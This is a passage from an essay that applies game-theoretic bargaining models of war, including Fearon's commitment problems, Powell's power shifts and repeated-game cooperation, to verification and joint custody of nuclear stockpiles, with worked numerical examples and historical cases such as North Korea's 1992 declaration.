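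In Lindsey's model a state can prove its position at no cost, as the Confederates did, but may prefer not to. Suppose a weak state has a 20% chance of winning if its enemy knows where it will attack and a 40% chance if the enemy guards the wrong place. If it reveals its weakness, it can negotiate a settlement worth 20% of the prize. If it keeps quiet and the enemy guesses wrong half the time, it has a 30% chance of winning. War costs it 5% of the prize, so fighting is worth 25%, and the state keeps its secret and fights. The enemy sometimes leaves the right place unguarded only because other states in the same position would be strong enough to attack elsewhere. Weak states can therefore provoke wars by being mistaken for strong ones, which does not happen in Fearon's model.

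One of Lindsey's historical examples is the atomic bomb. In 1945 American officials considered demonstrating it to Japan but decided not to, partly because Japan could have moved prisoners of war close to likely targets or concentrated its fighters against the bombers. States may also create uncertainty deliberately. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, show that two states that start with no secrets have reason to keep each other guessing about how much they arm, even though this creates a risk of war.

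Fearon doubts that hidden strength explains many wars. If it did, leaders in a crisis should take an opponent's refusal to back down as a sign that the opponent is stronger than they had thought, and lower their estimate of their own chance of winning. He knew of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way, although they often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight. Disagreements about strength may therefore come more often from poor judgement than from secrets. Poor judgement and secrecy are hard to separate in the Russian case. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, writes that many Russians looked down on the Japanese army, but suggests that the army's deliberate secrecy may have been the reason. Wilder changed his mind about who would win after counting guns, not because the enemy kept demanding his surrender. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*,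 adds that purely informational explanations often account poorly for long wars.

### Hidden stocks and cheap declarations

In a custody deal, the most important private information is how much dangerous material each state has. States would normally begin with baseline declarations, in which each lists what it holds and where. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, write that most states remain reluctant to make such declarations, and that verifying one means confirming that it is correct and complete. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the listed stores, but to check completeness they need to know that there are no others.

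Like B's announcement, a declaration on its own is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. If a short list brings better terms, a state with a hidden reserve will submit the same list as an honest state with no reserve. The other parties then have to choose between terms that would let a cheat keep its reserve and tougher terms that an honest state might refuse, such as searches anywhere in its territory. A good deal can therefore fail even though the declaration was true. Here a state usually wants to understate what it has, whereas in a crisis B wants to overstate its willingness to fight.

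Old records may not show whether a state has kept a reserve. The International Panel on Fissile Materials puts the uncertainty about past production of highly enriched uranium at 120 tonnes in either direction, according to *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021). That would be enough for about 5,000 nuclear weapons. An honest state with poor records could have trouble proving that it has no reserve.

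North Korea provided a test case in May 1992, when it gave its first declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated this from spent reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Fischer (1997) recounts in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that laboratory analysis pointed to several operations. The plutonium did not match the waste, and neither matched the history that North Korea had given for the fuel. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the inspectors could not rule out further plutonium, in "grams or kilograms".

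A mismatch does not prove that a state has lied. The IAEA's director general said that the inconsistencies were by no means unique and that states make many mistakes in their reports. But the United States had satellite images of two undeclared buildings of a type that usually holds nuclear waste, and North Korea had tried to disguise them with trees and other camouflage. When the inspectors asked to take samples there, North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. An honest state might also refuse, to protect its military secrets, so the refusal increased suspicion but did not show how much plutonium there was. At the end of 1995, the agency still could not confirm that the declaration was complete.

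Inspectors could test North Korea's declaration because it described how and when the plutonium had been made, and the samples contained traces of that history. If North Korea had declared only a weight, the inspectors would have had less to compare with the samples. A detailed declaration is harder to fake because a false history has to agree with every sample and record that the inspectors later obtain.

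### Making a false declaration costly

The penalty has to fall on states that lie. Charging every state a fee to submit its declaration would not help, because honest states and cheats would pay the same. Suppose a hidden reserve is worth G to its owner if nobody finds it, exposure would bring a penalty of L, and the chance of exposure is q. A state expects to gain from lying if (1 − q)G is greater than qL. With a 90% chance of exposure, a state would lie only if the reserve were worth more than nine times the penalty. With a 10% chance, the penalty would have to be at least nine times the value of the reserve to deter lying.

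The IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90–95% for the most sensitive material, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Its inspectors achieve this by measuring a random sample of containers, so a state cannot know which ones they will open. But this method covers only facilities that the state has reported. Inspectors cannot sample containers in an unreported store, and nobody can say with confidence how likely they are to find it. The penalty for being caught may also be small. Fischer notes that after the agency reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993, the council voted to "invite" the country to meet its obligations.

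Random checks work best when the number of possible hiding places is known. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests that a state could promise to limit its long-range missiles and regularly show that some of its silos are empty. A public random-number generator would choose the silos, and satellites would photograph them. If a state claimed that 100 silos were empty but ten held missiles, a random check of 20 would find at least one of those ten about 90% of the time. The check would not detect missiles hidden outside the silos, such as in a warehouse.

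A full list is also risky for honest states, since an enemy could use it as a list of targets. North Korea could reasonably fear that the United States would take its list and then abandon the talks. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose a way to commit to a complete list without showing it. The country divides its map into a grid, which for North Korea would have 151,200 points, and records what, if anything, is at each point. It then publishes a short code computed from all the entries. Nobody can work out the entries from the code, but the country cannot later change an entry without being detected. It can reveal the entries one at a time as the talks progress. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a warhead inventory system in which each side can likewise challenge the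 other's earlier commitments.

A state can commit to a false list as easily as to a true one, but the code prevents it from adding a store to the list after someone discovers the store. If the United States suspected a site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether the site was in its original declaration. Inspectors could wait for a scheduled visit to a declared site, but North Korea would have to accept a special inspection of an undeclared one. Philippe and colleagues argue that, because of this risk of exposure, it would be in North Korea's interest to declare everything at the start. The risk is real only if another state can find a suspicious site and North Korea lets the inspectors in. In 1992 American satellites found two such sites, and North Korea kept the inspectors out.

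## Fearon and Powell on shifting power: why a good deal may not be kept

Even if North Korea had declared all of its plutonium in 1992, inspectors had confirmed the list and every government had believed them, a lasting settlement might still have been impossible. To show why, Fearon considers states that have no private information. They agree on who would probably win a war, know each other's costs of war and understand each other's aims, which never change. Fearon argues that a commitment problem can still prevent a deal between them if striking first gives an advantage, if one side is growing stronger, or if the thing they are bargaining over is itself a source of strength. A shared store of weapons could involve all three conditions at once.

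### When it pays to strike first

In Fearon's basic model, A's chance of winning is the same whoever starts the war. Suppose instead that it is pf if A strikes first and ps if B does. A can expect pf − cA from attacking, so it keeps the peace only if its share x is larger than that. B can expect 1 − ps − cB from attacking, so it keeps the peace only if x is below ps + cB. A self-enforcing settlement therefore has to lie between pf − cA and ps + cB. If pf − ps is greater than cA + cB, no such settlement exists.

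Suppose two states keep their warheads in a shared store that either could seize, and that a war would do each of them damage equal to 0.2 of the value of what is at stake.

| pf | ps | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Self-enforcing shares for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | none |

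In the last row, A could expect 0.6 from seizing the store and B could expect 0.5, which adds up to more than the whole stake. Both estimates are correct because each is for the case where that side moves first. An even split would give each side 0.5, which is still better for both than the 0.3 each could expect from a war in which they attacked at the same moment with even chances. But A would do better by seizing the store than by accepting an even split, and any larger share for A would give B a reason to seize it.

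The gap between pf and ps depends partly on how the states design the store. If all the warheads are in one building and ready for use within hours, whoever takes the building may win outright. If the warheads are in one country and the missiles in another, or if a thief would need months to get past the locks, the other side has time to respond and the gap is smaller.

A weapon can favour the attacker in other ways without creating this problem. If it only makes attacking cheaper than defending, the range of settlements narrows but, according to Fearon, no commitment problem arises. If a technology makes stalemate less likely and total victory or defeat more likely, war may even become less attractive to leaders who care most about survival, because it is riskier.

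Schelling's householder and burglar each want to shoot only if they expect the other to, but in the last row of the table each side wants to attack whatever the other does, like Fearon's two gunslingers. The prospect of later dealings does not restrain the gunslingers, because one who is killed cannot retaliate. Caring more about the future can even make a settlement harder to reach, since the one-off cost of a war matters less to patient states. If the stake in the table paid out every year, the discount factor were 0.9 and each side's cost were still 0.2 of one year's stake, a gap of just over 0.04 between pf and ps would rule out every settlement.

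Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. If they were, leaders would conclude that one side was going to attack however they settled their disputes. He finds that even European leaders in July 1914, who held extreme views about the value of striking first, did not reason this way, and they had already lived in peace with the same military technology. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages add to other causes of war by narrowing the bargaining range. The range in the second row of the table is half as wide as in the first, so a state guessing its rival's limit has less room for error. A custody scheme would start without the reassurance of an earlier peace, because nobody would have lived alongside the new store before.

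### When one side is growing stronger

Fearon thinks preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, is a more common problem. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way. But a rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has a strong reason to offer concessions. Fearon's model explains why those concessions may not be enough to prevent war.

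In each period, A demands a share and B either accepts it or fights. A would win a war fought now with probability p1, and a war fought in any later period with a higher probability, p2. As before, the winner of a war keeps everything from then on, and δ is the discount factor.

Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B will give up without fighting. A war would then be worth (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB to B, which is the same as getting 1 − p2 − cB(1 − δ) in every period. A will leave B exactly that much. In the first period, the most A can do to keep B from attacking is to demand nothing, which gives B the whole stake, or 1. B therefore prefers to fight at once if its value for war is greater than one good period followed by the worse terms:

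(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB > 1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB].

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives Fearon's condition:

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

cB is measured in units of the whole stake for one period. If the stake is worth $100 a year, a cB of 2 means war costs B $200. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth $1,000 today. If A's chance of winning is now 0.3, B attacks when 0.9 × p2 is greater than 0.32, which means p2 is above about 0.356.

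A small rise in A's chance of winning can set off a war that would cost B two years' worth of everything in dispute. Suppose A's chance will rise to 0.4. If B fights now, it can expect $700 less the $200 cost, or $500. If it waits, it gets at most $100 this year and then $40 a year, which is worth another $360 today, for a total of $460, so it fights. If A's chance were going to rise only to 0.35, B would get $45 a year after the shift. Waiting would then be worth up to $505, which is more than B could expect from fighting, so A could keep the peace.

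The cost of war has so little effect because B bears it whether it fights now or waits. If B waits, A will offer it terms no better than what B could expect from fighting later, minus the cost of that war. This follows from Fearon's assumption that A makes all the demands. The danger is smaller when B has more say over the terms.

In this model, B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but its control of so much oil would have given it a great deal of leverage. Less competition among oil sellers would predictably have raised prices, whatever Saddam Hussein intended. Fearon also points out that B has a commitment problem of its own. If B could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept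 worse terms, A's growth would not weaken B's bargaining position, and B would have no reason to attack now.

German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's army would keep growing and that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, where it could destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for peace. Fearon thinks such a promise was not worth proposing because it was plainly unenforceable. Austria would later have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy whatever Russia had said. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so their fear of a stronger Russia mainly made them more willing to risk a war. Fearon doesn't claim that this fear caused the war by itself.

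A custody deal could face the same problem even if nobody touched the store. Suppose two states lock up their warheads on equal terms, and one then develops a better missile defence or a new kind of weapon. The stronger state could demand more control over the store, and the weaker one would have little choice but to agree. A state that expects to end up weaker when the talks begin may therefore refuse to sign.

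### When the stake is itself a source of power

In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted Finland to give up some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad in a European war. The islands were worth little compared with the war that followed, which both governments clearly wished to avoid. Fearon writes that the Finns were reluctant to give them up in large part because they did not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press them for more. Stalin had just forced his programme on the Baltic states and could not commit himself to not trying the same in Finland. Fearon suggests that this inability to commit may have led or contributed to the Winter War, and he notes that private information also caused problems in the talks.

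Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, shows that a state can have good reason to hand over something that makes a rival stronger, though the Finnish fear seems to suggest that it never should. In the model, state A demands a new division of territory in each period, state B accepts or fights, and A's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the period before. If a slightly larger share makes A only slightly stronger, the two never go to war. A takes one slice at a time, each just small enough that B would rather give it up than fight, which Fearon, following Schelling, calls "salami tactics".

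Peace can still be grim for B. Suppose that A's chance of winning always equals its share of the territory, that the discount factor is 0.9 and that war would cost B 2, as before. A can then take another 2% of the territory in each period. If A starts with half, it will have everything after 25 periods, and B would never have gained by fighting. But Fearon finds that where extra territory has only a small effect on military strength, concessions usually lead to a stable and roughly equal division.

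War becomes possible when even the smallest transfer of territory causes a sudden jump in power. Suppose that a territory yields $100 a year, worth $1,000 over time, and that A holds a fifth of it. War would cost each side $200. A would win with probability 0.45, or 0.55 if it also held a mountain pass just across the border. A's present share is worth $200 over time, and war is worth $450 − $200 = $250, so A would rather fight than leave things as they are.

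If B hands over the pass and almost nothing else, it keeps about $80 this year. From next year A can limit B to $25 a year, because war would then be worth only $250 to B. Those later payments are worth $225 today, so handing over the pass leaves B with about $305. Fighting now is worth $350, so B fights. If A could credibly promise to take 30% and never ask for more, A would have $300 and B would have $700, much more than either would get from a war, but A cannot make that promise credibly. If the pass raised A's chance of winning only to 0.48, B would do better to hand it over.

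A refusal leads to war only if the other side would rather fight than live with what it has. If A's chance of winning were 0.35 without the pass, war would be worth $150 to A, less than the $200 it already has. B would still keep the pass, and A would stay at peace with what it has. Fearon calls this a frozen status quo, and most custody proposals may end this way rather than in war. His model also suggests that war is most likely when power and territory are moderately out of line, so that one side is strong enough to want more but the other is still strong enough to resist. When they are roughly in line, or when one side is overwhelmingly strong, neither side has much to gain from fighting.

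Patience again makes agreement harder. If the parties can transfer something only in whole units, such as islands or warheads, each transfer shifts power by a small jump. The state that gives up a unit gains a period of peace but permanently weakens its bargaining position. Fearon shows that a state that cares enough about the future will refuse even a very small concession of a fixed size.

### Powell's single mechanism

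Powell argued in 2006 that a large and rapid shift in power causes all three problems. In a preventive war, the shift comes from outside the negotiations, such as from faster economic growth. When states bargain over a source of power, the concession itself causes the shift. First-strike advantages also involve such a shift, though less obviously. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the next chance to strike, which immediately shifts power toward the rival.

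Powell's condition rests on the point that a state cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could get by force, since it could always fight instead. A therefore cannot credibly promise B any share of future benefits that A will later be able to take. If the amount A can get by force is going to grow by more than war would destroy, no promise that B could believe will stop B from attacking.

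Suppose again that the stake is worth $100 a year, or $1,000 in all, and that war would destroy a fifth of it. If A's chance of winning is 0.3, war is worth $240 to A and $560 to B, and peace would save $200. Suppose A's chance will rise to 0.7 next year. War will then be worth $560 to A, or $504 in today's money. That is $264 more than A could get by force now, which exceeds the $200 saved by peace, so A can't credibly offer B enough to prevent war. If A's chance rose only to 0.5, the increase would be $120, and some deal could hold. No deal can hold if A's chance next year will be above about 0.61.

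In Fearon's preventive-war example, a rise in A's chance of winning to about 0.36 was enough to cause a war. This differs from Powell's result mainly because Fearon has A make all the demands and keep everything that peace saves, while Powell asks whether any terms could stop B from attacking. If A's chance will end up between 0.36 and 0.61, peace depends on how much say B has in later bargaining. A custody treaty could try to guarantee the weaker side a say, but A would have to honour that guarantee after becoming stronger.

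Powell finds a similar difference with jumps in power. If the dissatisfied state makes the demands, as in the example of the mountain pass, a jump of any size can cause war when the states are patient enough. If the satisfied state makes the offers and war destroys a fraction d of the stake, a jump can cause war only if it is larger than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 if war destroys a fifth. He considers jumps that large less plausible than small ones, but he has rivers and mountain ranges in mind, and a state's first nuclear weapon could well shift power more.

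Powell also treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem. Suppose that two states want an object worth $100 that they cannot divide, that each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and that the war would destroy a fifth of its value. Fighting is worth $40 to each. Tossing a coin for it would be worth $50 to each, so there is always a better option than war. But the loser of the toss can still fight. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, in which arbitration saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. Similarly, two states could draw lots for who holds a single store of weapons, but the loser would need a reason to accept the result.

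### What informational accounts leave out

Powell also complains that theorists had relied too heavily on hidden information. In most of their models, states that knew everything about each other would never fight. A state that knew the minimum its rival would accept would always concede that much, however much it was, to avoid the losses of war. In these models, war therefore happens only when a state offers too little by mistake.

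He thinks this gives an odd account of the 1930s. Britain and France were uncertain about Hitler's aims, and they made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. War became more likely as they learned more, and Britain fought once it was fairly sure what kind of adversary he was. A few days before the war began, Lord Halifax, the British foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

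Germany's uncertainty about whether Britain would fight makes the case harder to judge. On 25 August 1939, Hitler ordered an attack on Poland for the next day, then cancelled it within hours after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. He wanted time to see whether he could keep Britain out. Powell accepts that Hitler might have waited if he had been certain that Britain would fight. But Powell thinks the uncertainty affected when the war began more than whether it would happen, because Hitler attacked Britain in the summer of 1940, when it was plainly standing firm.

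Civil wars also support Powell's view. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. After a few years, both sides usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well, so secrets are a poor explanation for why they keep fighting. Powell says that many conflicts probably combine information and commitment problems. For custody, his argument implies that if a state fears a real shift in power, inspectors who confirm the shift is coming may make that state more likely to attack.

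Powell also describes a problem that requires no shift in power. Most models include the cost of war but not the cost of the weapons that deter it. If two patient states together spend 15% of their resources on deterring each other, and a war would destroy only 10%, at least one of them would rather fight and save the money afterwards, even if attacking gives it no advantage. President Eisenhower considered this problem in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. The country might then have to ask, he wrote, whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment. Custody could remove this motive for war if it made mutual deterrence much cheaper.

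### A laboratory test

It is hard to tell from history whether secrets or broken promises caused a war, because most crises involve both. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, separated the two in a laboratory. Players acted as the leaders of two countries, A and B, who had to divide a prize of 10 points. According to the paper's supplement, they played 17 rounds against changing opponents and earned 50 cents a point in nine rounds that the computer picked at random.

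Most of the game follows Fearon's preventive-war model. In the first stage the two countries, A and B, were equally strong, and a war gave each 5 points minus its own cost of fighting. A said how much of the prize it wanted, and B either agreed or went to war. If B agreed, A became stronger, and a war in the second stage gave A 7 points and B 3, again minus their costs. In some rounds the computer held A to its first demand, and in others A could change its demand after becoming stronger. Some players knew their opponent's cost of war, while others knew only that it was between 0 and 4 points.

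If fighting costs 2 points, B gets 3 points from fighting at once but only 1 from fighting later. If A can change its demand, it can ask for 9 points in the second stage, and B would do no better by refusing. If B foresees this, it should fight immediately. If the computer prevents A from changing its demand and both know the costs, A should ask for 7 points and B should accept. The theory therefore predicts no wars when the computer enforces the deal and certain war when it doesn't.

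Quek found that the commitment problem made conflict much more common. Whether the players knew each other's costs made no significant difference while power was shifting.

The first result is good evidence for Fearon's mechanism, because the only change was whether A could go back on its word. The second is weaker evidence against hidden information as a cause of war. When the computer did not hold A to its word, the theory predicts war whether or not the costs are secret, so secrecy could not make war any more likely. When the computer enforced the deal, an A that was unsure of B's cost would do best to demand 6 or 7 points. But the on-screen instructions gave every player a cost of 2, and a B with that cost loses nothing by accepting either demand, so secrecy had little chance to cause a war unless players made mistakes.

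The players were not national leaders, and they stood to lose only a few dollars. Quek argues that the small stakes may have made the effect look smaller than it is, since people are probably less trusting when a broken promise could lead to deaths. He also studied Japan's decisions just before the Pacific War and concluded that they supported the laboratory result.

### Giving up strength to avoid an attack

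Fearon's analysis of preventive war supports Schelling's point that a state close to a decisive weapon may gain by renouncing it. This may be the best theoretical argument for custody. Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. In the example with a stake of $100 a year, B attacks if A's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.4. If war also costs A $200, A can expect only $100 from it. But if A gives up enough of its future strength that its chance rises only to 0.35, B can accept peace as long as A demands nothing in the first year. After that year, A gets $55 a year, which is worth $495 today, almost five times what it could expect from war.

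*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) proves a formal version of this remark. In its model, states can bargain over the resources that decide who would win a war as well as over territory, and shifts in power then never cause war, however large or fast they would have been. A state that has given up its battleships cannot use them later, so the deal does not rely on a promise of good behavior that may be worthless.

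States have often made such bargains. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul limited his navy to two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States destroyed both finished ships and ships under construction, although its economy could have supported the largest fleet in the world. Chadefaux suspects that there are many more cases, because a state that expects trouble may quietly decide not to build the weapons. This makes the claim hard to test, since a war that never came close to happening leaves little evidence of what prevented it. He also acknowledges that arms control in the 1930s either failed to get started or failed to stop Germany's rise.

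His example closest to joint custody is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, which placed French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority. The Authority could fine rule-breakers but had no physical means of enforcement. But its monitoring could give early warning, and Germany's economy could grow without alarming France. Coal and steel suited this arrangement because an extra tonne of steel makes a country only slightly stronger, and turning steel into an army takes time.

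Chadefaux's theorem does not cover sources that add power in jumps, and he gives a state's first nuclear weapon as an example. A rising state might then be unable to give up the right amount of power. If it gives up too little, its rival still wants to attack, but if it gives up the weapon altogether, it may have to rely on its rival's promises instead.

The jump matters more at some stages of disarmament than at others. A weapon takes roughly 24 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A state with enough for 100 weapons would lose little by handing over 24 kilograms, but a state with only that much would be left with no weapon. Like surface fleets and troops near a border, large arsenals are therefore suited to gradual transfer, until only the last few weapons remain. States without a weapon can also accept limits more easily when they are far from having enough material than when they are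 a few kilograms short.

Other obstacles remain even without jumps. States cannot hand over knowledge, training or experience. Money and territory can provide income as well as military strength, so a rising state may refuse to give up economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Chadefaux also finds that Fearon's peaceful slicing can fail if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because the rising state would have to make a large sacrifice now for later benefits it hardly values.

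Custody could in principle make a sudden shift in power gradual by making the weapon slow to recover. Depositing a warhead would hardly change the balance of power if the owner could take it back and use it the same day. But if taking it back required a year of visible work, the owner's strength would return gradually and its rivals could respond during that time. The owner could also build new warheads elsewhere, however, so even a store that nobody can break into reassures rivals only for as long as it would take to build them.

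## The case that repeated dealings enforce agreements, and Fearon's reply

A rising state can't bind itself to be generous once it is strong, but many rivals expect to stay about equally strong for a long time. In the 1980s Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane, Kenneth Oye and other American political scientists argued that such rivals can enforce their own agreements, because each can respond to cheating by refusing to cooperate later. Fearon accepted this in 1998, but added that states also have reason to bargain longer over the terms of an agreement that will last.

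### How repetition can replace an enforcer

These cooperation theorists usually start from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two states can each keep a limit on their weapons or break it and race, with these payoffs in each period:

| | B keeps the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

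A and B each get more by racing, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both race and each gets 1, although each could have had 3.

Cheating becomes less attractive if the two players expect to meet again and don't know when their dealings will end. Axelrod (2000) writes that the shadow of the future, the weight that expected later dealings carry in a decision made today, gives even egoists a basis for cooperation. A player can use Tit for Tat, cooperating in the first period and then copying the other player's last move. Under grim trigger, a harsher strategy that makes the calculations simplest, a player stops cooperating for good after a single breach.

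Let T be the payoff from cheating, R the payoff from mutual restraint, P the payoff from mutual racing and δ the discount factor. Keeping the agreement forever is worth R/(1 − δ). A state that can cheat for k periods before the other side reacts gets T in each of those periods and P in every period afterwards, which is worth

T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both values by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that cheating doesn't pay as long as

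δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9, δᵏ is about 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so the agreement survives a delay of six periods but not seven. In today's terms, keeping the agreement is worth 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it lasts six periods and 30.9 if it lasts seven.

| Discount factor | Longest delay the agreement survives |
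|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 period |
| 0.8 | 3 periods |
| 0.9 | 6 periods |
| 0.95 | 13 periods |
| 0.99 | 68 periods |

Better inspection can therefore make up for impatience. If inspectors cut the delay from six periods to three, the agreement can hold between states with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9. But k includes the time taken to respond to cheating as well as to detect it, so prompt detection achieves little if governments then argue for years about what to do. A bigger reward for cheating shortens the delay that an agreement can survive. If T were 11 instead of 5, an agreement between states with a discount factor of 0.9 could survive a delay of only two periods.

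This theory is attractive because it doesn't require states to trust each other, share values or answer to a court. In Fearon's example, the threat of retaliation in kind gave each superpower a reason not to shoot down the other's spy satellites. Axelrod found similar restraint between enemy units that faced each other for long periods in the trenches of the First World War. Some laboratory evidence also supports the theory. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, describes a 2005 experiment in which Dal Bó compared games of a known length with games that ended at random but lasted equally long on average. Players cooperated more when they might meet again, even though they played no more rounds on average. Other experiments found smaller effects.

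States can also make their dealings more like a repeated game. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, repeats Schelling's advice to divide a large exchange into steps, and suggests linking an issue that arises only once to one that recurs. For example, a government that fears a sudden devaluation by a trading partner can threaten to retaliate in trade. Keohane thought international institutions help by spreading information, defining what counts as a breach, and bringing several issues together, so that a state that cheats on one has more to lose. A standing custody agency might do all of these things.

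Oye also requires that one round not substantially change the payoffs in later rounds. He calls this requirement restrictive, and custody may fail to meet it. Annual military budgets meet it fairly well, because a small increase this year leaves both sides able to respond next year. A surprise attack does not meet it when attacking is easier than defending. The theory therefore suits a limit on building weapons better than a store that one member could seize, because the victim of a seizure, like Fearon's dead gunslinger, may be unable to retaliate.

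Governments must also be free to respond in kind. Oye points out that arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival has cancelled one. Retaliation is also harder to aim when there are many members. If one of 20 states cheats and another responds by abandoning the agreement, it punishes the 18 states that kept the agreement as well as the one that cheated.

### Bargaining over which agreement to enforce

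Fearon objects that the repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out the choice of which agreement to make. It has a single cooperative outcome, so the players only decide whether to stick to it. Real states must first choose among many possible treaties, so his model adds an earlier stage in which two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but A prefers one and B prefers the other. Each state holds out until it decides to give way, and both lose out while there is no agreement. Once one gives way, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal the other wanted.

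The states look ahead to the second stage while they bargain. The condition for enforcing a deal is the same as above, except that R can now differ between the two sides. Suppose that mutual restraint produces 6 to share and the other payoffs are unchanged. With an even split and a discount factor of 0.9, the deal holds with a delay of up to six periods. If one side gets 4 and the other gets 2, the side with 2 is more tempted to cheat, and the deal holds with a delay of up to only two periods. A state that suffers more from a race will accept worse terms. If racing gave the disadvantaged side 0 instead of 1, it would keep the unequal deal with a delay of up to four periods.

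The states have a reason to hold out only when both deals are enforceable. If neither is, they have no reason to bargain seriously. If only one is, there is nothing to bargain over, and in an efficient equilibrium the side that likes it less accepts it at once.

Suppose an agreement would produce $100 a year, the two possible deals split this $70 to $30 in favour of one side or the other, and each side loses $20 a year until they agree. With a discount rate of 10% a year (a discount factor of roughly 0.9), the extra $40 a year from the better deal is worth $400 today, which is what a state gains if it holds out and the other side gives way. Each year of waiting costs the state $50, because it loses $20 and forgoes the $30 it could have had by giving way itself.

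A state is willing either to wait or to give way only if these balance, which happens when its rival gives way at a rate of $50/$400, or 12.5% a year. If the rate were higher, the state would keep waiting, and if it were lower, it would give up immediately. In any equilibrium with a chance of delay, each side therefore gives way at a constant rate that the other knows, but at a moment that the other can't predict. The two rates add up to 25% a year, so once a standoff has begun, it lasts four years on average. In general the average delay is

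(x − y) / (r[1 + cA + cB − (x − y)]),

where x and y are A's shares under its better and worse deals, r is the discount rate, and cA and cB are the yearly costs of having no agreement, as fractions of the yearly benefit.

The next table shows both effects of patience, assuming that a cheating state gets $150 a year until the other side responds.

| Yearly discount rate | Longest delay in responding that either deal survives | Average standoff over which deal to adopt |
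|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 years | 2 years |
| 10% | 3.5 years | 4 years |
| 5% | 7 years | 8 years |
| 1% | 35 years | 40 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles both figures. Patient states care more about the future benefits of better terms, and they lose less by holding out for another year. If it took five years to catch a cheat, states with a discount rate of 10% would have no deal worth negotiating, while states with a rate of 5% could keep a deal but might take eight years to agree on one.

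Such a standoff uses up the whole prize. Each side is willing to give way at any moment, so its expected payoff is no better than if it had given way at the start. At a 10% discount rate, that payoff is $300, compared with the $500 each could have expected from tossing a coin between the two deals on the first day. At 5%, the states wait twice as long but still get 60% of what the coin toss would be worth, so by their own reckoning they lose the same proportion. Anyone exposed to the risk of an accident during the race has more reason to mind the extra four years.

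Standoffs in the model can also be short. In some equilibria, one side is likely to give way at the start, and delays are shorter when the two deals are similar. In one of Fearon's examples, each state's gain over having no agreement is only 20% larger under the deal it prefers than under the other deal. With a discount rate of 10%, the states then settle within a year about 63% of the time, even in the least efficient equilibrium.

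When each side knows the other's costs, the model oddly implies that the state that suffers more from delay wins more often. If waiting costs B twice as much as it costs A, A has to be twice as likely to give way to keep B willing to wait. Fearon's second version avoids this result by making each state's cost private information. The costs lie between 1 and 2 times the yearly difference between the deals, and each state holds out for (1/r) × ln[c/(2(c − 1))] years, where c is its own cost and r is the discount rate. At a 10% discount rate, a state with a cost of 2 gives way immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one with a cost of 1.1 for about 17. By waiting, a state shows the other side that its cost of delay is low. More patient states again hold out for longer.

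### Standoffs over arms, trade and territory

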